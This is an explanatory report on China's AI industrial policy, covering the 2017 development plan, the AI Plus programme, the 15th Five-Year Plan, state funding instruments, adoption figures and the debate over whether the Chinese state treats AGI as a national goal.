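# China's AI industrial policy and the debate over making artificial general intelligence a national goal

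## What China's AI policy is, and what the argument is about

China's government has had a national plan for artificial intelligence since 2017. Most of its effort now goes into AI Plus, a programme for using AI in factories, farms, hospitals and government offices. Both are examples of industrial policy, in which a government chooses industries it wants to grow and helps them with money, public purchasing, favourable rules or protection from foreign rivals. Several Chinese companies say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Scholars, officials and executives disagree about whether the Chinese state has also adopted that goal, and whether it should.

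### Terms

AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed definition. *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by the consultancy Sinolytics, defines it by "human-like cognitive capabilities", meaning the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across domains. A system might meet that definition and still do worse than a competent accountant at accounting, so a country could be close to AGI by one definition and far from it by another. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), can also mean "general-purpose AI".

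A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. According to Singer and Sheehan (2025) in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek put Chinese developers at the global frontier when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Models lose this status quickly, and R1 is no longer considered a frontier model.

Training and running such models takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. China is short of the best chips because US export controls have restricted their sale to Chinese buyers since October 2022.

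Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Much of Chinese policy relies on these open-weight models. Singer and Sheehan point out that no province could sensibly train its own frontier model, but a province can build software for its hospitals or steelworks on DeepSeek's models or Alibaba's Qwen for a fraction of the cost.

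Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by firms, public bodies and households. A country can be good at inventing technology but slow to put it to use. Data from a state-backed think tank put the use of cloud computing at about 28% in China and roughly 60% in the United States. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China cites these figures in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of specialists' comments that a Stanford University project collected. They suggest that Chinese firms may not adopt technology as quickly as their reputation implies. Cloud services are not AI, but many firms would access AI through them.

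### Who decides, and how a decision travels

The Communist Party stands above the government and holds the real power over AI. Its Politburo, about two dozen leaders, sets the direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that direction into major plans, and ministries and agencies then write the detailed rules. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, gives this outline but warns that outsiders understand the internal politics poorly and that parts of the account are informed speculation.

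Four agencies matter most. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planner. Before 2023 its AI work was mainly building data centres, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT the leadership apparently put it in charge of coordinating AI policy across ministries. No one announced this publicly, and Sheehan cannot say how the coordination works or how well. The NDRC also leads the implementation of AI Plus. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses and, through subordinate bodies, many technical standards.

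The Ministry of Science and Technology probably wrote the 2017 plan and certainly led its execution. Since 2023 it has also served as the office of a Party commission on science and technology under Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's most senior leaders. It now advises the leadership on where science is heading and funds large national projects. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator, requires developers to register their models and put them through tests before release. The tests at first covered mostly political content, but recently they have also covered dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks.

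AI Plus shows how a decision moves through this system. Singer and Sheehan trace it to the 2024 Central Economic Work Conference, the leadership's yearly meeting on the economy. They called it a "policy meme" because for some months it had no division of labour or assigned tasks, but served as a rallying cry that helped officials and firms find resources. Local governments acted without waiting for details. By July 2025 the north-eastern province of Liaoning had promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, centred on the cities of Shenyang and Dalian.

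In August 2025 the State Council issued its formal Opinions on AI Plus (translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs). The Opinions, addressed to every province and ministry, set targets for the spread of AI up to 2035. MIIT, the CAC, the NDRC and other ministries followed with a plan specifically for manufacturing. CSET, in its translation *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, describes the plan as unusually detailed for a Chinese national AI policy. Chongqing, a municipality in the south-west, wrote its own five-year plan for AI. At the lowest level are sites such as the high-tech zone in the eastern city of Jinan, where, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the company Inspur Yunzhou is building a base for firms to try out AI for industrial software, one of more than 30 national bases of this kind.

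None of this is strictly law. Documents titled "Opinions" convey direction and priorities but do not bind anyone the way a statute does, as the National Law Review explains in *China Issues “Opinions on Promoting the Deep Integration of Technological Innovation”* (2026). Officials still act on them because they want investment for their province and a reputation for competence. They can also go too far. Schaefer describes local governments that raced to build data centres to hit their targets, often without checking whether the grid could supply them or whether anyone needed them. Planners in Beijing are now trying to regain control over where data centres are built.

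### The companies

Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, sums up the relation between state and firms with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state plans the electricity supply, the data centres, the training of engineers and the market for domestic chips. Companies then compete with one another, and cities bid against one another to attract them.

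| Developer | What it is | Who owns or funds it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Developer of open-weight models that grew out of a hedge fund | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds about two-thirds |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud company; makes the Qwen models | Stock-market investors |
| Moonshot | Start-up that makes the Kimi models | Private investors, Alibaba among them |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Start-up with roots in Tsinghua University; makes the GLM models | Stock-market investors since early 2026; local-government funds backed it earlier |
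| ByteDance | Owner of the video app Douyin; makes the Doubao chatbot | Founders, staff and private investors |
| Tencent | Owner of the messaging app WeChat; makes the Hunyuan models | Stock-market investors |
| Baidu | Search company; makes the Ernie models | Stock-market investors |
| Huawei | Telecoms and electronics maker; designs the Ascend AI chips | Its employees, by the company's own account |

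Huawei makes AI models and also sells the hardware meant to replace American chips. Yu says China protects Huawei and smaller Chinese chipmakers while they grow, through procurement mandates, tax breaks, and informal guidance to state-linked data centres to move away from the American supplier Nvidia.

DeepSeek is the company whose ownership has changed most. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 out of the research unit of High-Flyer, a fund that trades using mathematical models. By November 2026, a funding round of roughly 100 billion yuan had cut his stake to 67.4% and valued the firm at about US$86 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The new shareholders include the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the partly state-owned chipmaker SMIC and the private-sector company Tencent, according to The Standard's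 *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator*.

The state's reach extends beyond its shareholdings, though. Well before state companies bought shares in DeepSeek, Zhejiang province was reportedly screening investors who wanted to meet the company's leaders and had told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees had reportedly handed in their passports. Singer and Sheehan relay these reports, which are hard for outsiders to confirm.

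### The 2017 plan and what followed

In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set goals in three steps. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the sums in yuan.

| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
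| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications; make AI the main driver of industrial upgrading | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Be the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

Official figures put China's core AI industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the goal for that year and already above the goal for 2030. The figures appear in 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, a Bulgarian newspaper's summary of a Chinese state-media report. They are weaker evidence than they look, because officials decide which firms belong to the "core" industry, and sales of smart cameras can raise the total as much as sales of frontier models can. They also don't show whether China is on course to be the world's primary centre of innovation.

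The plan listed basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips among China's weaknesses. It also set a principle of market dominance, under which companies choose the technical route while government plans, supports and regulates. Some of the money came through existing channels. Governments set up an average of 238 new venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the plan directed that system toward AI.

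Singer and Sheehan divide the years after 2017 into periods and argue that China's leaders loosen control of technology companies for the sake of growth when they think the country is behind, and tighten it when they feel strong. Control was loose at first. Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI in 2017, against 38% for American ones, and officials thought of AI mainly as face recognition, speech recognition and factory automation. From 2020, with Chinese firms dominant in face recognition and the economy recovering fast from the first lockdown, the leadership cracked down on technology companies. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and the CAC wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

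ChatGPT arrived in November 2022, a month after the American chip controls, and showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind. In April 2023 the CAC drafted rules for generative AI that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the July 2023 version was milder. The NDRC signed it second, after the CAC, and the order of signatures is a fair guide to rank in the Chinese system.

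DeepSeek's R1 restored the leadership's confidence in early 2025, but this time the economy was weak, so the two pressures pushed policy in opposite directions. Four periods are also weak evidence for a cycle. The government then mostly promoted AI, through the AI Plus Opinions in August 2025 and the 15th Five-Year Plan, its programme for 2026 to 2030. It drew up the plan from recommendations by the Party's Central Committee, and the National People's Congress approved it in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. One clause commits the government to "explore" the development of AGI. In November 2026 NDRC officials confirmed that they would deepen AI Plus through 2030, China Daily reported in *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

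### Two questions that people run together

Whether Chinese firms should compete with American developers at the frontier and whether the Chinese state should adopt AGI as a goal are separate questions. Writers often treat them as one, which causes much of the confusion in the debate.

Chinese companies compete at the frontier, and the state can help them with chips, electricity and orders without having a view on where their models will end up. By March 2026 Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on one widely used index. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) compares that figure with the Five-Year Plan and describes the government's tone on AI as remarkably subdued. By contrast, Liang Wenfeng, who founded and controls DeepSeek, repeatedly told its investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to AGI, according to Jiang's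 *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026).

Adopting AGI as a state goal would be a more definite commitment, with a budget, an agency in charge, a date or a test, and officials whose careers depend on the result. Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that the Party has already gone most of the way and treats AGI as a top-priority project. Sinolytics wrote two months earlier that China had not officially made AGI a national goal.

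The answers to these questions can differ, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose an NDRC official runs part of AI Plus. She wants Alibaba and DeepSeek to match the best American models, because every assistant in a Liaoning machine shop runs on some general model, and a better open-weight model improves them all. She also worries that a foreign supplier could cut China off. So she argues for more compute and for domestic chips, and she answers yes to the first question.

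Then a colleague proposes writing AGI into the next plan as a target. She objects, which is consistent with her first answer. There is no agreed way to tell when a country has reached AGI, so she could not judge whether a province had done its share. She remembers the data centres and expects thirty provinces each to announce an AGI base. The government has also promised leading companies more freedom to choose their technical route on state projects, according to EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English text of the plan. A national AGI programme would have to choose the route for them.

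The opposite pair of answers is also possible. A scientist who thinks today's language models will never lead to general intelligence may care little whether DeepSeek catches OpenAI, but still want the state to fund a different approach to general intelligence. That scientist could cite the Five-Year Plan, which lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" under brain science, one of its areas of frontier research.

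## AI Plus: how China pushes AI into its industries

In April 2025 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, told a Politburo study session that Chinese AI should be strongly oriented towards applications, while also calling for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software. China, he argued, has plentiful data, a complete range of industries and many places to use the technology. Officials took up his argument in the Five-Year Plan, whose part on AI opens with much the same list of advantages, as Sinocism's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a machine translation of the draft put to the National People's Congress, shows. By then the State Council had turned the emphasis on applications into a programme, the AI Plus Opinions of August 2025.

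### Six areas and three dates

"AI Plus" means applying AI to a particular sector. The State Council first used the "Plus" formula in 2015 for "Internet Plus", when officials encouraged businesses and public services to move online. The new Opinions cover six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance, and global cooperation. Each area has its own list of uses, and Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* describes some as smart and others as questionable. Under science, the State Council calls for AI in philosophy as well as large models built for research. Under well-being, it lists AI-assisted diagnosis alongside AI that offers "spiritual comfort and companionship".

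AI Plus has targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. By 2027 the penetration rate of AI devices and agents should pass 70%. Agents are software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and the devices include phones, computers and industrial equipment. By 2030 the rate should pass 90%, and the "intelligent economy" should be an important source of growth. The 2035 target, which has no percentage, is for China to enter "a new stage" of intelligent economy and society. The Party has also promised to "basically" achieve socialist modernisation by that year.

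In one sentence, the Opinions tell officials to assess the risks that AI applications pose to employment and to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. Sheehan had not seen a higher-level Chinese document directly address unemployment from AI. He connects the sentence with protests by taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan against Baidu's driverless cars, and with rumours that the NDRC had commissioned a large study of the problem. The sentence includes no target, and everything around it is about speeding up adoption.

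### Why analysts read the percentages as signals

It is not obvious whether the 70% refers to people, firms, devices sold or devices in use, and the difficulty of the target depends on which it is. If any phone with a built-in AI assistant counts, the ordinary replacement of old phones will achieve much of the target. *AI锻造新优势 新一代智能终端迎发展红利* (2026), an article in the Chinese economic daily 经济参考报, reports that people in the industry already expect AI phones and AI computers to outsell those without AI in 2026. If the figure meant the share of factories in which an agent runs part of the production process, 70% by 2027 would look out of reach.

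Sheehan thinks the vagueness is normal and does little harm, because the number matters less than the reaction it sets off. He calls the process "call and response". The leadership publishes a document that sets out large ambitions and lists hundreds of things to "promote" or "encourage". Officials everywhere conclude that doing something visible about AI will earn them better performance marks and faster promotion. Companies and investors then move in, expecting subsidies and contracts.

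After the 2017 plan, Sheehan watched local governments and universities start AI projects that the central government had not ordered. A branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan on software to track people through security cameras. A development zone in the eastern city of Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved there. A middling engineering university in Shandong province opened a centre for medical and marine AI. Many such projects were wasteful individually. Sheehan believes the campaigns still sped up the industry, though he admits that nobody can fully separate their effect from growth that was coming anyway.

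The Five-Year Plan gives another reason to doubt that the percentages are quotas. It labels each of its 20 headline indicators "binding" or "anticipated". The eight binding ones include carbon emissions, forest cover and grain capacity. None of the 20 measures AI use. The nearest is the share of GDP from core digital industries, which is meant to rise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030 and is only "anticipated".

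When the ministries wrote their manufacturing policy in December 2025, they also had no agreed way to measure AI use and still had to "establish a system of application monitoring and evaluation metrics", in CSET's translation. If they build one, superiors could start checking the percentages.

### The plans that followed

Four later documents matter for industry. Their numbers are easy to mix up.

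| Document | Issued by | Main numbers |
|---|---|---|
| "AI + Manufacturing" opinions, published January 2026 | MIIT and seven other bodies | By 2027: 1,000 industrial agents, 500 typical applications, 100 high-quality industrial datasets |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | National People's Congress | By 2030: core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP |
| Information and communications plan, September 2026 | MIIT | By 2030: 3.8 trillion yuan of infrastructure investment; 9,800 EFLOPS of AI compute |
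| Electronics manufacturing plan, September 2026 | MIIT and NDRC | By 2030: industry revenue over 30 trillion yuan; 3.5% of revenue spent on research |

The Five-Year Plan's AI provisions cover compute, models and data. The plan calls for clusters of data centres at national hubs and says planners will study the case for "ultra-large-scale" ones. Developers are to work on general-purpose and specialised industrial models side by side and improve them through valuable uses. The same paragraph includes the clause on exploring paths to AGI. The plan also promises high-quality datasets in energy, transport, manufacturing, education, health and finance, and a system for the reasonable use of training data. A separate box restates the six areas of the AI Plus Opinions with more concrete uses, such as forecasting the output of wind and solar plants, assisting diagnosis in local clinics and breeding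 crops. Government offices, by contrast, are to introduce large models "safely, steadily, and orderly".

The communications plan hardly increases investment. The Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) gives the total as 3.8 trillion yuan, and the plan's table of indicators lists 3.7 trillion for the previous period. The money covers the sector's infrastructure in general, not only the machines that run AI. The compute target is more relevant to AI. One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second. The target measures peak capacity, not how much of that capacity will be used.

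The 30 trillion yuan target in the September electronics plan is for the revenue of the whole industry, including phones, televisions, solar cells and batteries, though it counts only firms above the government's size threshold. Revenue was 17.4 trillion yuan in 2025, according to an MIIT figure quoted in *中国计划到2030年算力供给能力实现大幅增长*, an article in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. Reaching the target would take growth of about 11.5% a year. In the first half of 2026, revenue rose 18.5% to 9.41 trillion yuan and profits nearly doubled, according to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan to build*. The target is not very demanding compared with that growth, although half a year is a short period to judge from.

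The order of the plan's 17 tasks suggests its priorities. Work on every stage of chipmaking comes first, from design software and materials to manufacturing and packaging. The plan also supports AI clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips. Later tasks cover the products that would bring AI to consumers and factories: phones, computers, glasses, and terminals for cars, shops and industrial sites.

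In March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, the head of the NDRC, said China's AI-related industries would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030 (Xinhua, *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030*, 2026). The 2017 plan also set a figure of 10 trillion yuan for related industries for 2030.

### The instruments, and how much money is in them

**Guidance funds.** In a guidance fund, the state puts up part of the money, invites other investors to add more, and has managers buy stakes in firms in favoured industries. In March 2025 the NDRC announced a national venture capital guidance fund meant to draw in about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. The government hopes other investors will contribute most of that sum. A National AI Industry Investment Fund began in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, and the ministries name it in the manufacturing opinions as a source of finance. Provinces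 also have their own funds. Fujian describes a set of government funds of around 100 billion yuan in its plan for emerging and future industries, though these cover far more than AI.

The central government and state-owned banks and companies have set up three chip funds, raising about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The third chip fund is also a founding investor in the AI fund, so adding the two together counts some money twice. How well managers have spent the chip money is much disputed.

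**Bank lending.** Bank of China, a large state-owned bank, said in January 2025 that it would provide 1 trillion yuan of finance over five years to companies along the AI supply chain. This is by far the largest sum that a single institution has promised. But because loans have to be repaid, they suit a company that owns buildings and servers better than a start-up with 30 engineers and no steady income. To widen access, the Five-Year Plan calls for more long-term loans and more loans without collateral for manufacturers that want to digitalise.

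**Subsidised compute.** The ministries encourage local governments to give firms "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which cover part of the bill for renting time in a data centre or using a model. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of compute vouchers, 300 million of model vouchers and 100 million of vouchers for training data. Vouchers bring customers to data centres, which matters to local governments that built excess capacity. The Five-Year Plan also provides for government bodies to buy or lease compute themselves.

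**Procurement.** There is no official total for what Chinese public bodies spend on AI. The Five-Year Plan calls for government to buy more products of domestic innovation. The ministries also rely on policies for the "first set, first batch and first version" of a product. These are meant to make the first purchase easier, because a hospital or power company rarely wants to be the first customer for an untested machine. The ministries also encourage central state-owned enterprises, whose leaders the Party or government appoints, to open their operations to large trials of AI.

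**Standards.** MIIT and the national standards body run committees on AI, data, AI chips and security. Without agreed standards for how hardware and software fit together, a factory that has written its software for Nvidia's chips cannot easily move to Huawei's. In a Xinhua explainer on the electronics plan, an engineer at a state research institute called for standards for high-speed links between chips, for matching software to hardware and for cooperation between AI agents.

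**Pilot zones** are places where firms test AI before using it at full scale. They include the national pilot bases described earlier, training grounds for humanoid robots, and the high-tech zones that local governments already run. The officials who run them have budgets, land and a reason to show results.

China's planners are also trying to stop firms and provinces from all crowding into the same business, which they call "involution" or "rat race" competition. The electronics plan promises warnings when an industry is building too much capacity, and the manufacturing opinions tell firms to specialise. These efforts are in tension with call and response, which relies on firms and provinces rushing in together.

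Money may be the tighter limit. Sheehan cites estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group that government revenue in China fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to about 19% in 2025, largely because local governments earn less from selling land. Some local governments have stopped paying contractors on time. Private investment in Chinese AI companies also fell, from about $25 billion in 974 deals in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 510 deals in 2024, according to the data provider ITJuzi. Sheehan adds, however, that Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and the province of Guangdong are better off than most places and are where new uses would start anyway.

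His investment figures end in September 2025, and DeepSeek's latest funding round alone, at roughly 100 billion yuan, is larger than the 2024 total. Nearly all of what he wrote about smaller firms could still hold, because a steel mill that wants AI needs a specialist to install it, and DeepSeek's funding doesn't pay for one.

### One industry, from the ministries to a circuit-board line

Electronics is a good industry to follow, because every level of government has published something on it.

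In the first appendix to the national "AI + Manufacturing" opinions, as translated by CSET, the ministries set four tasks for electronics manufacturers. Manufacturers should use AI to design and simulate components, which would reduce the number of physical prototypes they build. They should make production lines that can switch quickly between small batches of different products. They should inspect circuit boards and chip packaging automatically and trace each fault to its cause. They should also track the carbon footprint of their products. A separate national plan for digitalising electronics makers sets targets for 2027: computer control of more than 85% of key processes at the larger firms, at least 100 ready-made solutions for typical problems, and at least 100 specialist service companies.

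The next level is the province, and the city of Shanghai ranks as one. Its industry commission published a two-year plan for smart devices on 11 October 2025, about six weeks after the AI Plus Opinions and more than two months before the ministries finished their manufacturing policy. The plan, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市智能终端产业高质量发展行动方案（2026—2027年）* (2025), aims for a smart-device industry worth over 300 billion yuan by 2027, with at least three consumer brands with global influence and output of at least ten million each of AI computers, AI phones and newer AI devices. It also offers to help the city's conventional computer factories convert fully to AI computers.

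Under the opinions, a hypothetical Shanghai factory that assembles circuit boards for personal computers could get several kinds of help. A team of experts may visit as part of the "In-Depth Tour" campaign. Official directories list firms that can install industrial AI. If the company is small, it may get vouchers to help pay for compute and models. The ministries also plan to name 1,000 benchmark enterprises, and a factory on that list gains standing with officials and customers.

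The second appendix describes what the ministries would like the factory to do in return. The manager first measures the plant against national standards for data management and smart manufacturing, then picks a few uses for AI with a clear benefit. She fits sensors to "dumb" equipment, meaning machines that produce no data. She gathers drawings, fault records and the working knowledge of experienced staff into databases, and perhaps appoints a chief data officer. She rents computing power from a cloud provider first, and buys servers only if the data are sensitive and the plant is already well digitalised.

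Suppose she chooses inspection. The ministries advise adjusting an already trained model with a small set of labelled pictures of defects, then tracking how many faulty items the system lets through and how many good ones it rejects. If the line makes 10,000 boards a day and 100 are faulty, a system that misses 2% of the faulty boards and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones will let two faulty boards through and send 99 good ones back for a person to check. Stricter settings would catch more faults but also send back more good boards. She has to decide which error costs more, test the system on the real line, and review it regularly.

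She is not required to do any of this. The ministries write most of the appendix as instructions, with verbs such as "establish" and "formulate", but they call the document "Guidelines". The work is also harder than it was under Internet Plus. A restaurant could join a delivery app in an afternoon, but changing how a factory inspects its boards takes either skilled engineers on staff or a specialist firm that learns the plant, and many small manufacturers have neither.

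Shanghai counts the AI computers its factories make, even if the production line uses no AI, while the ministries want factories to use AI in production. A local official who needs good numbers by 2027 will probably find it easier to increase the output of AI devices than to get factories to adopt AI.

### What is known about adoption

The best regular figures on how many people use AI come from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys internet use, mainly by telephone. It put the number of people using generative AI (tools such as chatbots that produce text, images or code) at 249 million in December 2024, 515 million in June 2025 and 602 million, about 43% of the population, in December 2025. DeepSeek's sudden fame early in 2025 must have contributed to the rise. The totals count someone who uses a model all day at work the same as someone who asks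 it for a recipe now and then. CNNIC's percentage should not be compared with the 70% target, because nobody has said that the target refers to people.

Officials also publish figures for AI use in tokens, the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. According to the National Data Administration, Chinese users and businesses consumed about 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 and over 30 trillion a day by the end of June 2025. Token counts measure how much the models are used, but they are a poor measure of the value of the work. An agent that tries a task five times and fails uses more tokens than one that succeeds at once.

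The evidence is much thinner for firms. In early 2025, a series of hospitals, local governments and state companies announced that they had installed DeepSeek's models. Sheehan cites a review, published a few months later in the newsletter ChinAI, that found this adoption "shallow, narrow, and slow". An announcement records only a purchase, often a cheap one because the model is free to download. Neither CNNIC's telephone survey nor the token count shows whether anyone at these organizations used the models afterwards.

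## Whether AGI is already a goal of Chinese policy

AI Plus has targets for devices, agents and the "intelligent economy" but none for AGI. The Chinese term that can mean AGI, 通用人工智能, appears in other official documents and entered the Five-Year Plan in March 2026. But no national plan sets a budget, deadline or test for AGI, and analysts disagree about whether China's leaders are committed to it or are only keeping the possibility open.

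### The official wording, 2017 to 2026

The State Council used the term "general AI" (通用人工智能) once in the Chinese text of its 2017 plan for AI, in a box on eight fields of basic theory. It appears in the last of five research topics under big-data intelligence, 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI". The term does not appear in the plan's goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030.

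Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council asked researchers for "hybrid enhanced intelligence" whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. The plan defines this as systems with a "human in the loop", in which people and machines work together, so it is not AGI in the usual sense. Still, the State Council wrote about exceeding human intelligence here and did not do so when it mentioned general AI.

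Little money followed. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" over whether China is racing towards AGI. The Skeptic estimated that the government's AI "megaproject" spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects and built no giant cluster of chips.

The top leadership took up the term in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. The official summary of a Politburo meeting on the economy called on officials to attach importance to developing general AI, create an environment for innovation, and attach importance to guarding against risks (要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险). According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, no earlier Politburo summary had promoted general AI. The rest of the passage, translated in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy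 Renaissance*, is about industry, including China's strength in electric cars.

Party newspapers often explain such phrases after they appear. A couple of months later People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, ran an article titled 重视通用人工智能发展, which repeats the Politburo's words almost exactly. Its author contrasted specialised AI, which can do only particular tasks, with general AI, which can draw inferences as people do. The author wrote that general AI could combine text, images and speech, and could use related experience to solve new problems creatively. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026) quotes the passage, and ChinaTalk adds that the author thought general AI was still in its "early stages".

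MIIT then included general AI in a round of funding, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. According to ChinaTalk, the projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, by 2025. American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The 1,024-GPU target reflects what officials thought general AI required soon after the Politburo meeting. It is a poor guide to their views now, since the ministry's electronics plan of September 2026 supports clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

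Local governments did more. Within weeks of the Politburo meeting, the city of Beijing published measures to promote general AI and a partnership plan for the industry. According to Heide, the city would subsidise compute through a partnership between Alibaba's cloud company and a local supercomputing centre, and would draw on neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei if it ran short. Nine organisations would pool training data. The city also wanted independent bodies to test models and supported research on "intent alignment", which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Johnson quotes a phrase from the measures, 探索通用人工智能新路径 ("explore new paths to general AI"). Those paths included robots and systems modelled on the brain.

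Anhui province adopted a three-year action plan for general AI and helped host a national competition in Wuhu that drew more than 300 teams. Inner Mongolia held its own contest, with over 120 companies, in a city known for its data centres. In April 2025 Shanghai invited work on five branches of general AI: embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

National leaders stopped using the term AGI in their main statements on AI. Chan found no mention of it in Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 and no direct reference to it in the AI Plus programme. The closest passage is one in which the government encourages research along "various AI paths", according to CSET's summary of the State Council's Opinions.

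The term returned in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The plan encourages innovation in AI agents, robots and systems that handle several kinds of data, then adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which Trivium translates as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. In November 2026, NDRC officials describing their work up to 2030 talked about deepening AI Plus.

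### One term, two translations

The Chinese term combines words meaning "general-use", "human-made" and "intelligence". It can mean either AGI or a single system that does many different jobs, such as ChatGPT. Systems like ChatGPT are already widely available, but there is no general agreement that anyone has built AGI. The translation therefore affects what officials appear to have asked for.

| Official text | If the term means AGI | If it means general-purpose AI |
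|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | Fund theory that may one day lead to human-level AI | Fund theory for systems that can do many tasks |
| Politburo, April 2023 | Take human-level AI and its dangers seriously | Take ChatGPT and similar models, and their dangers, seriously |
| MIIT funding round | Pursue human-level AI with 1,024 GPUs | Build large models of modest size |
| Contests in Anhui and Inner Mongolia | Find uses for something that does not exist yet | Find uses for large models |
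| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Look for ways to reach human-level AI | Look for better ways to develop general models |

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science policy at CSET, think the dispute is a distraction. They told The Diplomat that their team had read thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found people using the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They said that Pei Wang, a colleague of the AGI advocate Ben Goertzel, proposed the Chinese term as a name for the same idea. Goertzel liked its word order but kept "AGI" in English because he thought people might misread "GAI".

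This is good evidence of how researchers use the term, but weaker evidence of what a Politburo drafter meant in 2023, because the drafter did not have to follow Wang's usage. None of the three national passages quoted above includes the English abbreviation "AGI", but DeepSeek's founder used it when he told an interviewer in 2024 that AGI was the company's destination.

The contests are the clearest evidence for reading the term as "general-purpose AI". The organisers in Wuhu called their event a competition for innovative applications of general AI, and no one could apply human-level AI in 2023. Some winners could claim provincial subsidies if they set up their projects locally. Chan reads Beijing city's measures the same way and thinks that AI and general AI are almost interchangeable in such texts, because the measures offer support that any AI company would want.

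The People's Daily article is less clear than either camp suggests. Chan and ChinaTalk's Skeptic cite it as proof that the Politburo meant something ordinary, and much of its description fits a model that handles text, pictures and speech. But the author also wrote that general AI is 又称强人工智能, "also known as strong AI", a term Chinese scientists use for AGI. For example, Liu, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) gave their paper on the dangers of 强人工智能 the English title *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They worried that such systems might develop a consciousness that people could not control. Gao Wen, a co-author, has briefed Xi on AI.

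Other Chinese readers were just as divided over the Politburo's term in 2023. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, defined it as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", according to Heide. On the day of the meeting, brokerage analysts told clients that the term meant machines that think like people, then recommended watching seven "smart" industries, including cars and household appliances. The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated the term as AGI.

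The case for reading "general AI" as "AGI" is stronger in the Five-Year Plan. In the same paragraph, the planners use a different term when they tell developers to work on general-purpose large models alongside industry-specific ones. If "general AI" meant only those general-purpose models, the planners would be telling companies both to build them and to look for a way to build them, so they probably meant something beyond today's models. Their phrase is also very close to one the city of Beijing used in 2023, when the "new paths" were robots and brain-inspired systems. The similarity does not prove that the planners borrowed the phrase, but it fits a government that wants research on several approaches.

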